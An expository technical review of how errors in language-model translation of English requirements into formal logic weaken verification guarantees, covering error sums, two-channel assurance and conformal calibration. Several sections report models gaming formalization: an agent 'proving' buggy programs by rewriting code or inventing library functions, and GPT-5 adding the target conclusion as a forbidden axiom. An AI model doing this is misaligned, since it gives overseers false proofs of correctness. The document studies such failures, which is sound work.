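If P and Q are both formal, a program can compare them by checking whether anything satisfies P but not Q, and whether anything satisfies Q but not P. If one of them is somebody's intent, a person has to make both checks. Vatsa and colleagues compared 546 mutated cloud policies with their originals. They found 302 more permissive, 48 less permissive, 44 incomparable and 126 equivalent, and the other 26 comparisons timed out. The mutations were deliberate, so these proportions don't indicate what mistakes language models make.

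Incomparable formulas can be particularly misleading, because fixing the visible half of the error may leave the other half in place. Suppose the translator returns

H = G(open → F G stop)

which means that whenever the door opens, the arm eventually stops and never moves again. H is too strong in one respect, since it forbids the arm to resume work after a reset. It is too weak in another, since it allows the arm to stop late. The model checker rejects the controller and shows a run in which the arm restarts after the operator's reset. An engineer sees that this run is fine and deletes the inner G. The result is formula C, which passes.

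### Does a sound checker certify the whole pipeline?

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that a system is still certified when it relies on a language model's translation, at least when that translation goes to a sound checker. Their main example is Sudoku. A neural network proposes a solution, a program checks it against the rules, and a conventional solver takes over if the network keeps failing. They prove that any solution the system returns satisfies the constraints. The proof is short because every returned solution has either passed the checker or come from the solver. They then consider adding an autoformalizer, a language model that translates English into a formal language. In their view, this only adds to the part that proposes solutions, and the system remains certified because a sound checker still tests the result.

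The theorem takes the specification 𝒞 as given. That is fine for Sudoku, whose rules were fixed in advance. With an autoformalizer, the model writes 𝒞, so it supplies both the answer y and the standard y is checked against. The theorem remains true, but it guarantees only that y satisfies whatever specification the model wrote.

Kong and colleagues support their argument with a system that proved 95.08% of the problems in miniF2F, a mathematics benchmark. But miniF2F supplies its problems already formalised, so the score measures proving, not translation. They acknowledge the difficulty elsewhere, listing incorrect translation into a solver's language among the failures of models that use tools, and noting that one Sudoku system's perfect record holds only "given perceived inputs". If that system misreads a digit, it solves the wrong puzzle. Their case for autoformalizers should likewise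 be qualified, since it holds only if the translation is correct.

Every verdict in Lahiri's pipeline comes with machine-checked evidence, but he refuses to call the workflow "end-to-end formal verification" because nobody has proved that the translations or the description of the environment are correct. He aims for high measured accuracy instead.

One of his experiments comes close to directly testing Kong and colleagues' claim. Lahiri assembled 206 pairs of a Python program and a property. In half of them, the program was known to violate the property. He then asked an agent to write a version of each program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and let it revise its work in response to the verifier without further restrictions. The agent "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. The verifier accepted all of these proofs, but because the two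 rates were the same, a successful proof gave no indication of whether the Python program satisfied the property. In 57% of the false proofs the agent had rewritten the code, in 35% it had restated the goal using library functions it had invented, and in the remaining 8% it had relied on an explicit assumption. A model that judged each program without a verifier was right 72% of the time.

Lahiri's full pipeline prevents most of this by making the model define the library functions and state its assumptions about the inputs before it sees the property. Software then freezes these, along with the translated program, before the search for a proof begins. Of the pipeline's 128 verdicts, 118 (92%) were correct, and it gave no verdict on the other 78 pairs. The gain came from restricting the translator, since Dafny's verifier was sound in both experiments. The 92% doesn't reflect errors in translating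 English into a property, because the benchmark supplied each property as a Python assertion.

When Lahiri ran the proving and refuting halves separately, 11 verdicts contradicted the benchmark's labels, and he traced each one:

- Six correct programs failed because the specification was too strong. It lacked a condition that the English description never stated, such as that a modulus must be positive.
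- Three buggy programs passed because the specification was too weak. The model had added a condition, for example that a list contains only integers, which excluded the inputs that exposed the bug.
- One buggy program passed because the model defined Python's "max" function by copying the program's own faulty loop.
- In one case the benchmark's label was wrong.

### When an easy specification pays

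Lahiri attributes the unrestricted agent's behaviour to its incentive, which was only to find a proof. The same incentive can arise in the arm example. If the door can open while the arm is moving, and the brake takes thirty steps to stop it, no controller can satisfy formula A. A model that has to deliver a controller, a formula and a proof can then either report failure or write formula C instead of A.

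Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether models take advantage of this freedom. They define formalization gaming as a translation error that allows a proof that a faithful translation would not, regardless of the model's intentions. They gave 303 short logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and asked each model to write the axioms, the theorem and the proof in Lean. In some runs they told the model to prove the conclusion true, and in others to prove the same conclusion false. Unless the premises contradict each other, a faithful translation can support at most one of these proofs.

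Researchers found no systematic gaming when a model wrote everything in one pass. Models told which answer to prove reported failure in 40–76% of cases. They proved both directions for only 3–11% of problems, and some of those problems were faulty. When a prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough, unfaithful translations accounted for a larger share of the wrong answers (about 35%, against 16% without the hint), but the counts were 17 and 12.

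The researchers then split the work into two stages. The model first wrote its axioms and theorem, then had to prove the theorem without changing either. This made matters worse. GPT-5 added axioms at the proving stage in 107 cases, although the instructions forbade it, and in more than half of those the new axiom was the conclusion it had to prove. A simple comparison of the axioms from the two stages reveals such additions. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise in the first stage, and the comparison misses that error because the axioms are the same in both stages.

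In one problem, a premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule linking Tokyo to those Olympics, which the premises don't include. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, couldn't complete the proof, added the conclusion as an axiom, and still reported "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that one reading of the premise would make the theorem trivial, and chose that reading. The proof succeeded and its answer, "true", matched the answer key, so an accuracy test would have counted this as a success.

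These results seem to conflict with Lahiri's 98%. One plausible explanation is that Kim and colleagues gave their models an acceptable way to give up, while Lahiri's unrestricted agent had to keep working towards a proof. GPT-5's extra axioms tended to appear after earlier proof attempts had failed, which fits this explanation. But the tasks and models also differed, and the search for gaming relied partly on another language model as judge. That judge missed a case in which DeepSeek-R1 had turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores. The search found no systematic gaming, but this does not show that the translations were faithful.

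### Keeping the model out

Vatsa and colleagues give the model a smaller job, so its mistakes matter much less. They chose this design because of an experiment in which models explained cloud policies in English and then, in a fresh session, rebuilt each policy from the explanation. Among the reasoning models, the rebuilt policy was equivalent to the original between 36% and 94% of the time.

Their tool, PolicySummarizer, starts with a policy that somebody has already written and produces a readable description of what it allows. It works as follows:

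1. A program converts the policy into a finite automaton that accepts exactly the permitted requests.
2. It extracts from the automaton a regular expression (a pattern that matches text) for the files or other resources that the policy opens up. This expression is exact but often unreadable.
3. A language model proposes a simpler expression.
4. A program counts the strings that both expressions match and divides by the number that at least one of them matches. A score of 1 means that they agree completely, up to a fixed length.
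5. If the score is below a threshold chosen by the user, the tool discards the model's version and returns the exact one.

In the paper's example, a musician wants to publish certain songs and lyrics. The exact expression is more than 4,000 characters long, and the model reduces it to one short line with a score of 1. Across 546 Amazon policies, the model's version matched the exact expression in 497 cases and had essentially no overlap with it in 27. Comparing the two expressions reveals those 27 failures, so the user loses only some readability.

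If the threshold is below 1, a summary that omits one confidential file among a million harmless ones can still pass, because its score is very close to 1. Even a perfect score covers only strings up to the length limit, which was 100 characters for the Amazon policies. The model is outside the trusted base only if the threshold is 1 and the limit is long enough for every resource that matters.

The same design could work for a model that simplifies a long LTL formula, because a program can compare the simplified version with the original. But it can't work for translating English into the first formula, because there is no exact original to fall back on when the model gets it wrong.

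## How translation error lowers the confidence in a final guarantee

No program can certify that a formula matches the intent, so the guarantee should include the probability of a mismatch. Suppose the verifier proves that the arm violates its formula with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, quote the same figure as the maximum failure rate per hour for flight-critical functions in aviation. How close the final guarantee comes to the proved bound depends on everything in the trusted base.

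### The error sum

If the system violates the intent even though the verifier approved it, then either something outside the proof was wrong or the proved bound allowed the violation. Write

- t for the chance that the formula accepts behaviour nobody intended,
- w for the chance that the world model leaves out something that can really happen,
- g for the chance of a grounding error, meaning that the atomic propositions don't match what the sensors or the code report,
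- k for the chance that the proof checker accepted a false proof, and
- b for the proved bound on violating the formula (zero for a full proof).

Then

P(system violates the intent) ≤ t + w + g + k + b

because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The inequality holds however the errors depend on one another. A gap in the English requirement counts towards t, since t compares the formula with the intent and not with the sentence.

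With these invented values, the sum is about 1.7%:

| Source of error | Chance |
|---|---|
| Translation (t) | 1% |
| World model (w) | 0.5% |
| Grounding (g) | 0.2% |
| Proof checker (k) | 0.0001% |
| Proved bound (b) | 0.0000001% |

Even if every other component were perfect, a 1% translation error would raise the total from the proved bound of 10⁻⁹ to 1.0000001%. Tightening the proof to 10⁻¹² would be wasted effort because it would barely change this total, while halving the translation error would nearly halve it.

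Safety engineers call this calculation a sum of doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend it, along with a version that multiplies the confidences together on the assumption that they are independent. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend either for general use, because both give very low confidence in any large argument and mostly ignore how the argument is organised. One of their examples, taken from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), is the claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. This requires noticing a new kind of attack (48% confidence), revising the safety case (81%) and removing the system (56%). The sum of doubts leaves no confidence in the claim, and the product leaves about 22%.

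In that example, Bloomfield and Rushby consider the product exactly right because every step has to succeed and each estimate already assumes that the earlier steps did. A verified system is similar, since a correct proof about the wrong formula is useless. When the doubts are small, the choice of calculation hardly matters. Using the product changes the table's figure from 1.70% to 1.69%.

### Doubt about a formula is not a failure rate

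The sum mixes two kinds of probability. Littlewood and Rushby separate uncertainty in the world, such as how a fair coin will land, from uncertainty about the world, such as whether the coin is fair. The bound b usually describes the first kind, and t describes the second. The formula in the file is either right or wrong, and it stays that way every time the door opens. If a factory installs 1,000 cells with one formula that has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 99% chance that no cell has the error and a 1% chance that all of them do.

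A safety claim therefore needs both a failure rate and a degree of confidence in that rate. Experts can rarely be certain that a claim about reliability is true, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) call "the inevitability of uncertainty" in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. For the arm, the claim might be that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹, with 99% confidence. Reducing this to a 1% chance of failure assumes the worst case, in which a wrong formula always leads to failure.

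A wrong specification often doesn't make the system wrong. Any controller that satisfies the overly strict formula B also satisfies A, and even under C an ordinary controller may stop the arm promptly. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which the specification has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the system has a 50% chance of being correct even then. The bad specification therefore adds only half a percentage point to the chance that the system is incorrect. They admit that their probabilities were "plucked from the air".

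A controller that stops late will usually hurt nobody. Suppose that with such a controller one door opening in 10,000 ends in an injury, because someone has to reach into the arm's path during those thirty steps. If there is a 1% chance that formula C let such a controller through, the risk at the next opening is 1% of 1 in 10,000, or one in a million. That is much less than 1%, but a thousand times the proved bound if the bound applies to each opening. Over 20,000 openings (twenty a day for almost three years), however, a late-stopping arm has an 86% chance of hurting somebody, which makes the overall risk 0.86%. So for a system with a long life, the chance that the formula is wrong can be a fair estimate of the chance of eventual harm. The estimate is even better if a planner searches for whatever the formula permits.

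### Fifty requirements

A real cell has many requirements. If there are 50, the translator has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong, and errors are independent, then the chance that all are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. That leaves a 39.5% chance of at least one wrong formula. If errors aren't independent, the chance of at least one wrong formula can be at most 50 × 1% = 50%. It can be as low as 1%, but only if all 50 formulas are wrong whenever any one is, as when they share a single misunderstanding. A translator that writes U for every "until" makes errors that cluster in this way, so a project is less likely to contain any error than if errors were independent, but more likely to contain several.

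To be 95% confident that all 50 formulas are correct, a team needs an error rate of at most about 0.1% for each. If the errors are independent, the limit rises only to 0.103%. The best model in Newcomb and Ochoa's test was wrong 17% of the time on a single attempt. At that rate, and with independent errors, the chance that all 50 formulas are correct is below one in 10,000.

Dalrymple and colleagues apply an expression of the same form, (1 − ε)ⁿ, to world models, where n is the number of time steps. Here n is the number of requirements, so running the arm for longer doesn't create new translation errors, though it gives an existing error more chances to affect the outcome.

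Bloomfield and Rushby's method would give a much higher confidence for an argument that deals with hazards one by one. It averages the confidence in each part, weighted by that part's share of the risk. Confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%, with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, give 90.5%. Fifty equally important requirements at 99% each would give 99%, whereas multiplying their confidences would give 60.5%.

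Both numbers can be right because they are probabilities of different events. If one of the fifty hazards, picked at random, occurs, there is a 1% chance that the formula meant to deal with it is wrong. The chance that at least one formula in the set is wrong is 39.5%. The second figure applies to a guarantee that the system meets all its requirements, and to a system that runs long enough to encounter every hazard.

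### Adding a simple second channel

Engineers seldom rely on a single safeguard. The UK's Sizewell B nuclear plant has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody claimed it was free of faults. It was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a thousand. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby worked out how to combine a claim that one system is reliable with a claim that the other is "possibly perfect".

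Let p be the probability that the complex channel fails on a given demand, and q the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. The plant is unprotected only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. The model's pessimistic assumption is that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. For known p and q, learning that the simple channel has a flaw somewhere doesn't change the chance that the complex one fails on this particular demand, so the probabilities can be multiplied, and the chance that both channels fail on it is at most p × q.

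Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary channels doesn't give the probability that both fail, because some demands are hard for both, so a failure of one makes a failure of the other more likely. For the same reason, we can't multiply the error rates of two translators that may mistranslate the same sentences.

A channel is "perfect" here if it never violates the critical properties as they should have been specified, even if the written specification differs. Littlewood and Rushby reject "has a valid proof of correctness" as a substitute for "perfect" because the specification may be flawed, so a relay circuit with a valid proof of formula C can still be imperfect.

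In practice assessors don't know p and q, and a doubt about the requirements may affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby collect such shared doubts in a separate term, c, and assume the system is certain to fail if one of them is justified. The bound becomes

c + (1 − c) × p × q

with the assessors' average estimates in place of p and q. With c = 10⁻⁵, p = 10⁻³ and q = 10⁻², it is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. They take the value of c from regulatory practice, since UK guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends claiming no less than 10⁻⁵ for faults common to several channels. Regulators were thus unwilling to trust shared requirements beyond one in 100,000 long before anyone proposed that a language model should write them.

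How much translation errors weaken the guarantee depends on which term of the bound they enter. Suppose the arm has an ordinary controller and a simple relay that cuts the motor's power. Engineers build the controller from the English requirement and never see the translated formula, which the team uses only to verify the relay. A 1% chance of translation error then raises q from 1% to about 2%, and the bound rises from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. If the team instead builds or tests both channels against the translated formula, the 1% belongs in c, and the bound rises to slightly over 1%, more than 300 times as high as when the error affects only the relay. Ambiguity in the English requirement also belongs in c, because it can mislead both the engineers and the model.

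Littlewood and Rushby's model suits a translator fairly well in one respect. To treat q as a probability, they imagine the simple channel's program as a random draw from all the programs that its development process might have produced. This is a thought experiment for a human team, but a language model with random sampling does draw its formula from a distribution. The separation condition is hard to meet, because the appeal of automatic translation is that one formula can serve the controller, the tests and the monitor.

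In February 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one judged healthier couldn't send its commands. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning computer ignored it unless both control computers had failed. According to Littlewood and Rushby, the fault was a mistaken idea of how to judge the computers' health, which appeared in the requirements of several components. A perfect translation of those requirements would have reproduced the mistake. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check properties taken from the safety case for the whole system rather than the requirements of individual components.

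A second channel also causes problems if its formula is too strong, because either channel can stop the arm. Under H, the arm never moves again once the door has opened, so a relay verified against H would shut down production no matter how good the main controller is.

Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, show how to avoid estimating c. Assessors state how confident they are in a limit for each channel, then "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If they are 95% confident that p is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that q is below 10⁻⁴, they can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million (10⁻⁸). The claimed failure rate is far lower than either channel's, but so is the confidence in it lower than for either channel. A doubtful translation would reduce the 85% without changing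 the 10⁻⁸.

### Testing a system that has also passed a proof

A team can also add a different kind of evidence. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) modelled an argument that a safety system fails on at most one demand in a thousand. The argument has two "legs", formal verification and testing. Verification depends on a correct specification, and testing depends on a correct oracle, the means of deciding whether a test run passed. Littlewood and Wright assume that every system passes verification if the specification is wrong, and that every test run passes if the oracle is wrong. This assumption is pessimistic for a formula like B, which good systems fail, but close to the truth for D, which is true of every run that starts with the door closed.

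In one example, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the system passes verification and 4,602 tests. The remaining doubt about the claim is only 0.022% if the test oracle is right whenever the specification is wrong, but 9.8%, about 450 times as much, if the two are always wrong together. Tests that take their pass criterion from the translated formula come close to the second case. If formula C is the oracle, an arm that stops after thirty steps passes every test that runs long enough for it to stop.

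Littlewood and Wright also report a more encouraging example, in which each leg alone leaves a doubt of 12% and the two together leave 4.5%. This result depends on the odd assumption that the oracle is right 71% of the time when the specification is wrong, but only 38% of the time when the specification is correct. The text gives the covariance between specification correctness and oracle correctness as 0.075, but the probabilities printed beside it, which yield the 4.5%, imply −0.075. With a covariance of +0.075 and everything else unchanged, their formula gives about 9%. A second leg still helps, but much less, when wrong specifications tend to come with wrong oracles, as one would expect if both have the same source.

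### When a successful proof counts against the formula

A translator's error rate on a benchmark is probably too low to use as t in the error sum, because teams rely on the formulas that pass verification, and weak formulas pass more easily.

Suppose a language model translates 1,000 requirements, each for a different controller, and 5% of the resulting formulas are too weak while the rest are correct. Suppose also that the verifier can prove 90% of the weak formulas but only 40% of the correct ones, because many first designs don't work. It then proves 45 of the 50 weak formulas and 380 of the 950 correct ones. Of the 425 proved formulas, 45 are wrong, or 10.6%, which is more than double the 5% error rate among all the translations.

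Passing is still evidence that a controller is good. If a correct formula is unprovable only when the controller violates the intent, 60% of the controllers were bad to begin with. Of the 425 that passed, 400 are good: 380 with correct formulas and 20 with weak formulas that would also have passed with correct ones. A pass therefore raises confidence in the controller from 40% to 94%, even though it lowers confidence in the formula from 95% to 89%.

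Asking for a new translation after each failure makes a proof less trustworthy. On the same assumptions, all 575 controllers that failed are bad, so any proof obtained in a second round must be about a wrong formula. If the translator makes new errors at the same rate, that round adds about 24 such proofs, and the share of wrong formulas among those proved rises to 15%. Sampling translations until one passes is enough to cause this, even if the translator has no incentive to cheat.

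Littlewood and Wright found cases where the effect is strong enough to reduce confidence in the system as well. In one, an assessor is 99.972% confident in the safety claim before the system passes verification and 77.064% confident afterward. The assessor initially thought the specification had only about a 0.03% chance of being wrong, but also believed that almost every system has faults. The assessor therefore expected a system to pass against a correct specification only about once in a thousand attempts, but always to pass against a wrong one. Passing raises the probability that the specification is wrong to about 23%, and in this example a wrong specification almost always means an unsafe system. In another case, 10,006 tests without a failure bring confidence to 99.96%, and adding a successful verification lowers it to 96.7%.

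Littlewood and Wright used a computer to search for parameters that would produce such results, and they take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs like these. The assumption that any system passes against a wrong specification also exaggerates the effect, though they think the effect could survive a milder assumption. In general, a proof lowers confidence in the formula whenever wrong formulas are easier to prove than correct ones, so a surprisingly easy proof is a reason to reread the formula.

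### One discounted formula or several

A team can account for possible translation error in two ways. It can verify a single formula and reduce its confidence in the result, as the error sum does. This is simple but doesn't change how the arm behaves. If the translator returned C, the arm still stops late, and the team only reports a 1% doubt. Alternatively, the team can verify against a set of specifications or a probability distribution over them, which the definition by Dalrymple and colleagues allows.

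When the translator produces a set of formulas, the strict rule is to require the controller to satisfy all of them. If the translator returns C on one attempt and A on another, a controller that stops late satisfies C but fails A, and the team learns of the failure. A controller that passes also meets the intended requirement, as long as at least one formula in the set is at least as strict as the intent. The rule also counteracts the selection effect, because a controller can't be accepted just because it satisfies a weak formula that is easy to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar approach to modelling people, in which the world model lists the ways a person might behave and the verifier checks the specification for each of them.

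The drawback of combining translations is that the specification becomes stricter. Adding C to A does little harm, since it only requires that the arm eventually stops even when the operator presses reset just as the door opens. Adding B or H would rule out good controllers. Suppose each of three independent translations has a 5% chance of being too weak and a 5% chance of being too strong. All three will be too weak only about once in 8,000 cases, but at least one will be too strong 14% of the time. If the three translations share their misreadings, the chance that all are too weak rises back towards 5%.

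With a distribution over formulas, the team gives each formula a weight and requires the controller to satisfy formulas whose weights add up to, say, 95%, so a single odd translation can't block a good design. But a planner can then ignore the other 5%, and it will tend to ignore whichever formulas slow the work down most. The obvious way to choose the weights is to run the translator many times and count how often it returns each formula, which gives a high weight to a common mistake. If it returns C nineteen times and A once, C gets a weight of 95%, and an arm that takes thirty steps to stop meets the threshold exactly. If every formula had to hold, the single A would have ruled that arm out.

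## Statistical bounds on how often a translator is wrong

The 1% translation error rate in the previous section was invented. Measured rates from 2025 and 2026 range from about 2% to more than 80%.

Wang and colleagues report much of that range themselves. They tested translators on LTL and two related logics. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time windows such as "within 12 to 50 time units", and SpaTiaL adds spatial relations between objects. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a translator that can output only symbols that LTL's grammar allows, and compares it with general-purpose models that are now old.

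| Translator | Test | Wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned by the makers of the NL2TL benchmark | NL2TL benchmark | about 2% | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, one symbol at a time | 182 robot tasks, LTL | 12.6% | Sundarsingh and colleagues |
| LLaMA-3-8B, fine-tuned | SpaTiaL | about 15% | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 with 20 worked examples | NL2TL benchmark, STL | 48% | Wang and colleagues |
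| GPT-5.2 with 20 worked examples | NL2TL benchmark, LTL | 50–65% | Wang and colleagues |
| NeuroNL2LTL | its own test set | 72.2% | *NeuroNL2LTL* |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 5 worked examples | the same test set | 84.6% | *NeuroNL2LTL* |

### Why the numbers disagree

T5 is years older and far smaller than GPT-5.2, so general ability can't explain why it did so much better. It probably did better because fine-tuning taught it the benchmark's conventions, which 20 examples can't fully convey. In one STL instruction, a rule linking two propositions is followed by "this scenario has to always hold for the first 3 to 12 time units". GPT-5.2 applied this time window once, to the whole rule, but the reference formula opens a new window every time the first proposition is true. The English supports GPT-5.2's reading at least as well, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

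Scoring also introduces errors. The benchmark's equivalence checker allows only for reordered arguments and a few standard rewrites, so it might reject formula E when the reference is the equivalent formula A. No translator can get a perfect score, because the 114 instructions noted earlier have conflicting reference formulas. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports a worse case from another test set, a requirement so garbled that even the reference formula didn't make its meaning clear.

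The choice of prompt affects accuracy about as much as the choice of model. On the same 182 robot tasks, Sundarsingh and colleagues measured Lang2LTL at 53.5% correct with its original worked examples and 82.9% with examples they wrote. *NeuroNL2LTL* reports 2.1% for the same system on a test set where the translator must work out from context what the symbols refer to.

*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that success falls as formulas get larger and as temporal operators nest more deeply, while the length of the English sentence predicts success less consistently. But GPT-5.2's error rate on LTL was highest for instructions with at most two propositions (65%, against 50% for those with more). Almost all of its errors on these simpler instructions were a wrong operator or a wrong scope, the kinds of mistake that separate formulas B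 and D from A. Newcomb and Ochoa likewise found that their difficulty ratings predicted errors poorly. Every model was right every time on one requirement they had rated hard, while translations of a plain sentence about a call in which only the caller may talk often left out one of its two parts.

Results from first-order logic look much better. This logic can express "every" and "some" but has no operators for time. A survey by Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, concludes that frontier reasoning models achieve strong results when somebody supplies the vocabulary, meaning the symbols and what each refers to. The evidence comes from Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025), *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, who wanted to know why GPT-4 appeared to be right about 52% of the time on one benchmark and about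 80% on another. They blamed the scoring:

- The benchmark with the lower figure, FOLIO, checks whether a conclusion still follows from its premises after translation. One bad sentence in a story can therefore cost as much as a story in which every sentence is wrong.
- The benchmark with the higher figure, MALLS, compares truth tables in a way that ignores "every" and "some". A formula about some country gets full marks against a reference about every country.

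When they supplied the vocabulary and had a solver test for equivalence, even modest models such as GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini did well.

That doesn't explain GPT-5.2's 48%, because the NL2TL benchmark also supplies the vocabulary, in the form of placeholders such as "prop_1". The remaining explanations are the difficulty of temporal operators, the benchmark's conventions and the choice of prompt, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. GPT-5.2 is also no longer current. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), which includes single runs of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, reports that only large cloud models reach usable accuracy without fine-tuning.

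Results are also mixed outside temporal logic. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) had models write specifications for C programs and used them to judge whether each program met its English requirement. This method was less reliable than having a model reason informally about the program, mainly because the specifications were often unfaithful or unprovable, so correct programs were rejected.

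A team therefore can't look up an error rate for its translator. It has to measure one, on requirements like its own.

### Scores for individual formulas

The team also can't tell from an average error rate which formulas are wrong. To find them, it needs a score that tends to be higher for wrong formulas. The usual measure of such a score is its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong formula scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. The AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 if every wrong formula scores higher than every correct one.

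*Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that an obvious warning sign, how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words, misses errors in formal translations. Five models translated reasoning problems into SMT-LIB, the standard input language for a family of automatic solvers. Compared with answering directly, using a solver changed accuracy by amounts ranging from +34.8% on one logic benchmark to −44.5% on FOLIO.

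Their alternative is to measure how much the structure of the generated programs varies. They sample five programs for each problem, parse them, and count how often each SMT-LIB grammar rule occurs. If the programs have nearly the same structure, the choice of rules is predictable and the "grammar entropy" is low. On logic tasks, this score predicted wrong final answers with an AUROC above 0.93. Other tasks needed other scores, and a combination of scores cut wrong answers by 14% to 100% while leaving few questions unanswered. These results don't measure how often the formulas themselves are wrong, because a solver can still reach the right answer from a wrong formula.

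### Conformal calibration

A score ranks formulas by how suspect they are, but a cutoff is still needed to decide which ones to trust. Conformal calibration sets this cutoff so that an error rate stays below a chosen level.

Suppose a team has 99 requirements with reference formulas and uses a scoring method to rate how suspicious each formula looks. Then a new requirement arrives. If it is the same kind of requirement as the others, the score of its correct formula is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined order. The chance that this score is at or below the 95th smallest of the original scores is therefore at least 95%. If the team keeps every candidate formula that scores no higher than that cutoff, the resulting set contains the correct formula with a probability of at least 95%.

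"The same kind" here means that the 100 requirements are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. Exchangeability is the only assumption, so the 95% is valid even with a poor model or a useless score. However, a useless score makes the sets too large to use.

### Asking for help one symbol at a time

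Sundarsingh and colleagues apply this to a translator that builds an LTL formula symbol by symbol. At each step:

1. The system asks GPT-4o ten times for the next operator or proposition.
2. It discards malformed replies, merges synonyms, and treats each answer's share of the remaining replies as the model's confidence.
3. It keeps every answer whose share reaches the calibrated cutoff. If only one answer survives, that answer goes into the formula.
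4. If several survive, a second model, DeepSeek v3, goes through the same procedure, and the system keeps only the answers that survive for both.
5. If there are still several, the user chooses. If the right answer is missing, the user stops the process and the translation counts as a failure.

In the paper's example of step 2, GPT-4o gives five replies. One is malformed, two are "red box", one is "red package" and one is "green bottle". The system merges "red package" with "red box", which leaves the box with 75% and the bottle with 25%.

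The steps within a formula depend on one another, so they aren't exchangeable. Sundarsingh and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole formulas. For each of 200 labelled tasks, they record the lowest share that either model gave to the correct symbol at any step of the correct formula. For a target of 99%, the cutoff is the second-lowest of these 200 shares.

They then prove that the finished formula is equivalent to the instruction with a probability of at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate the user will tolerate. In the proof, the correct symbol survives the cutoff at every step with that probability. The system picks it if it is the only survivor, and otherwise the user does. The theorem assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks and that the user always recognises the correct symbol, which for the arm would mean knowing the difference between U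 and W.

Suppose a version of the system that includes W has written "G(open → (stop", and GPT-4o proposes U eight times and W twice. With a cutoff of 15%, the system keeps both. If DeepSeek then proposes U ten times, the system drops W and writes formula B without asking anyone. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the calibration allows for how often the second model removes the right answer. That allowance is only an average over all tasks.

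In tests with targets of 95%, 97% and 99%, the success rates were 94.4%, 96.8% and 99.2%. At the 99% target, the user had to help with 0.378% of steps, the often-quoted figure, and at least once with 4% of formulas. Without DeepSeek, the second model, these figures rose to 7.4% of steps and 36.5% of formulas, so it saves the user a great deal of work.

The 99.2% is based on only about 200 translations, since each figure averages ten runs of 20 test tasks. Averages over exactly 200 translations would be multiples of 0.5%, and these aren't, so the actual counts must have differed a little from the description. Two errors in 200 independent trials would be compatible with a true error rate between 0.1% and 3.6%.

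Most mistakes came from misplaced parentheses. For example, the translator turned an instruction to go to a monument, take a picture and stay there into a formula that required the robot to be at the monument from the first step.

Sundarsingh and colleagues also tested the old calibration on a different kind of task, such as relaying messages and answering people's questions. At the 99% target, the success rate was 84.5%, so errors were more than fifteen times as common as intended. The share of formulas that needed the user's help rose only from 4% to 6%, a change unlikely to alert anyone to the problem.

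### Accepting or withholding a finished formula

Wang and colleagues' system, SCP-NL2TL, leaves the translator unchanged and averages two scores to decide whether to release a formula it has produced. For the first score, a model translates the formula back into English and another model grades how well the result matches the original instruction. For the second, the translator produces five formulas for the same instruction, and the score is the share that falls outside the largest group of equivalent formulas.

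Agreement among the five translations is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. GPT-5.2's STL translations were wrong 77.8% of the time when they disagreed with one another and 37.5% of the time when they agreed. Repeating the translation shows where the model is inconsistent, but it can't detect a misreading that the model produces every time. On STL, the average of the two scores has an AUROC of 0.71, slightly better than either score alone. The average has an AUROC of 0.71 on LTL and 0.92 on SpaTiaL.

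The threshold comes from labelled translations. Let n be their number and α the error budget. The system accepts formulas from the least suspicious upwards for as long as

(wrong formulas accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 200 examples and an error limit of 10%, the method can accept at most 19 wrong formulas, because (19 + 1)/(200 + 1) is just under 10%. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next, unseen formula as wrong.

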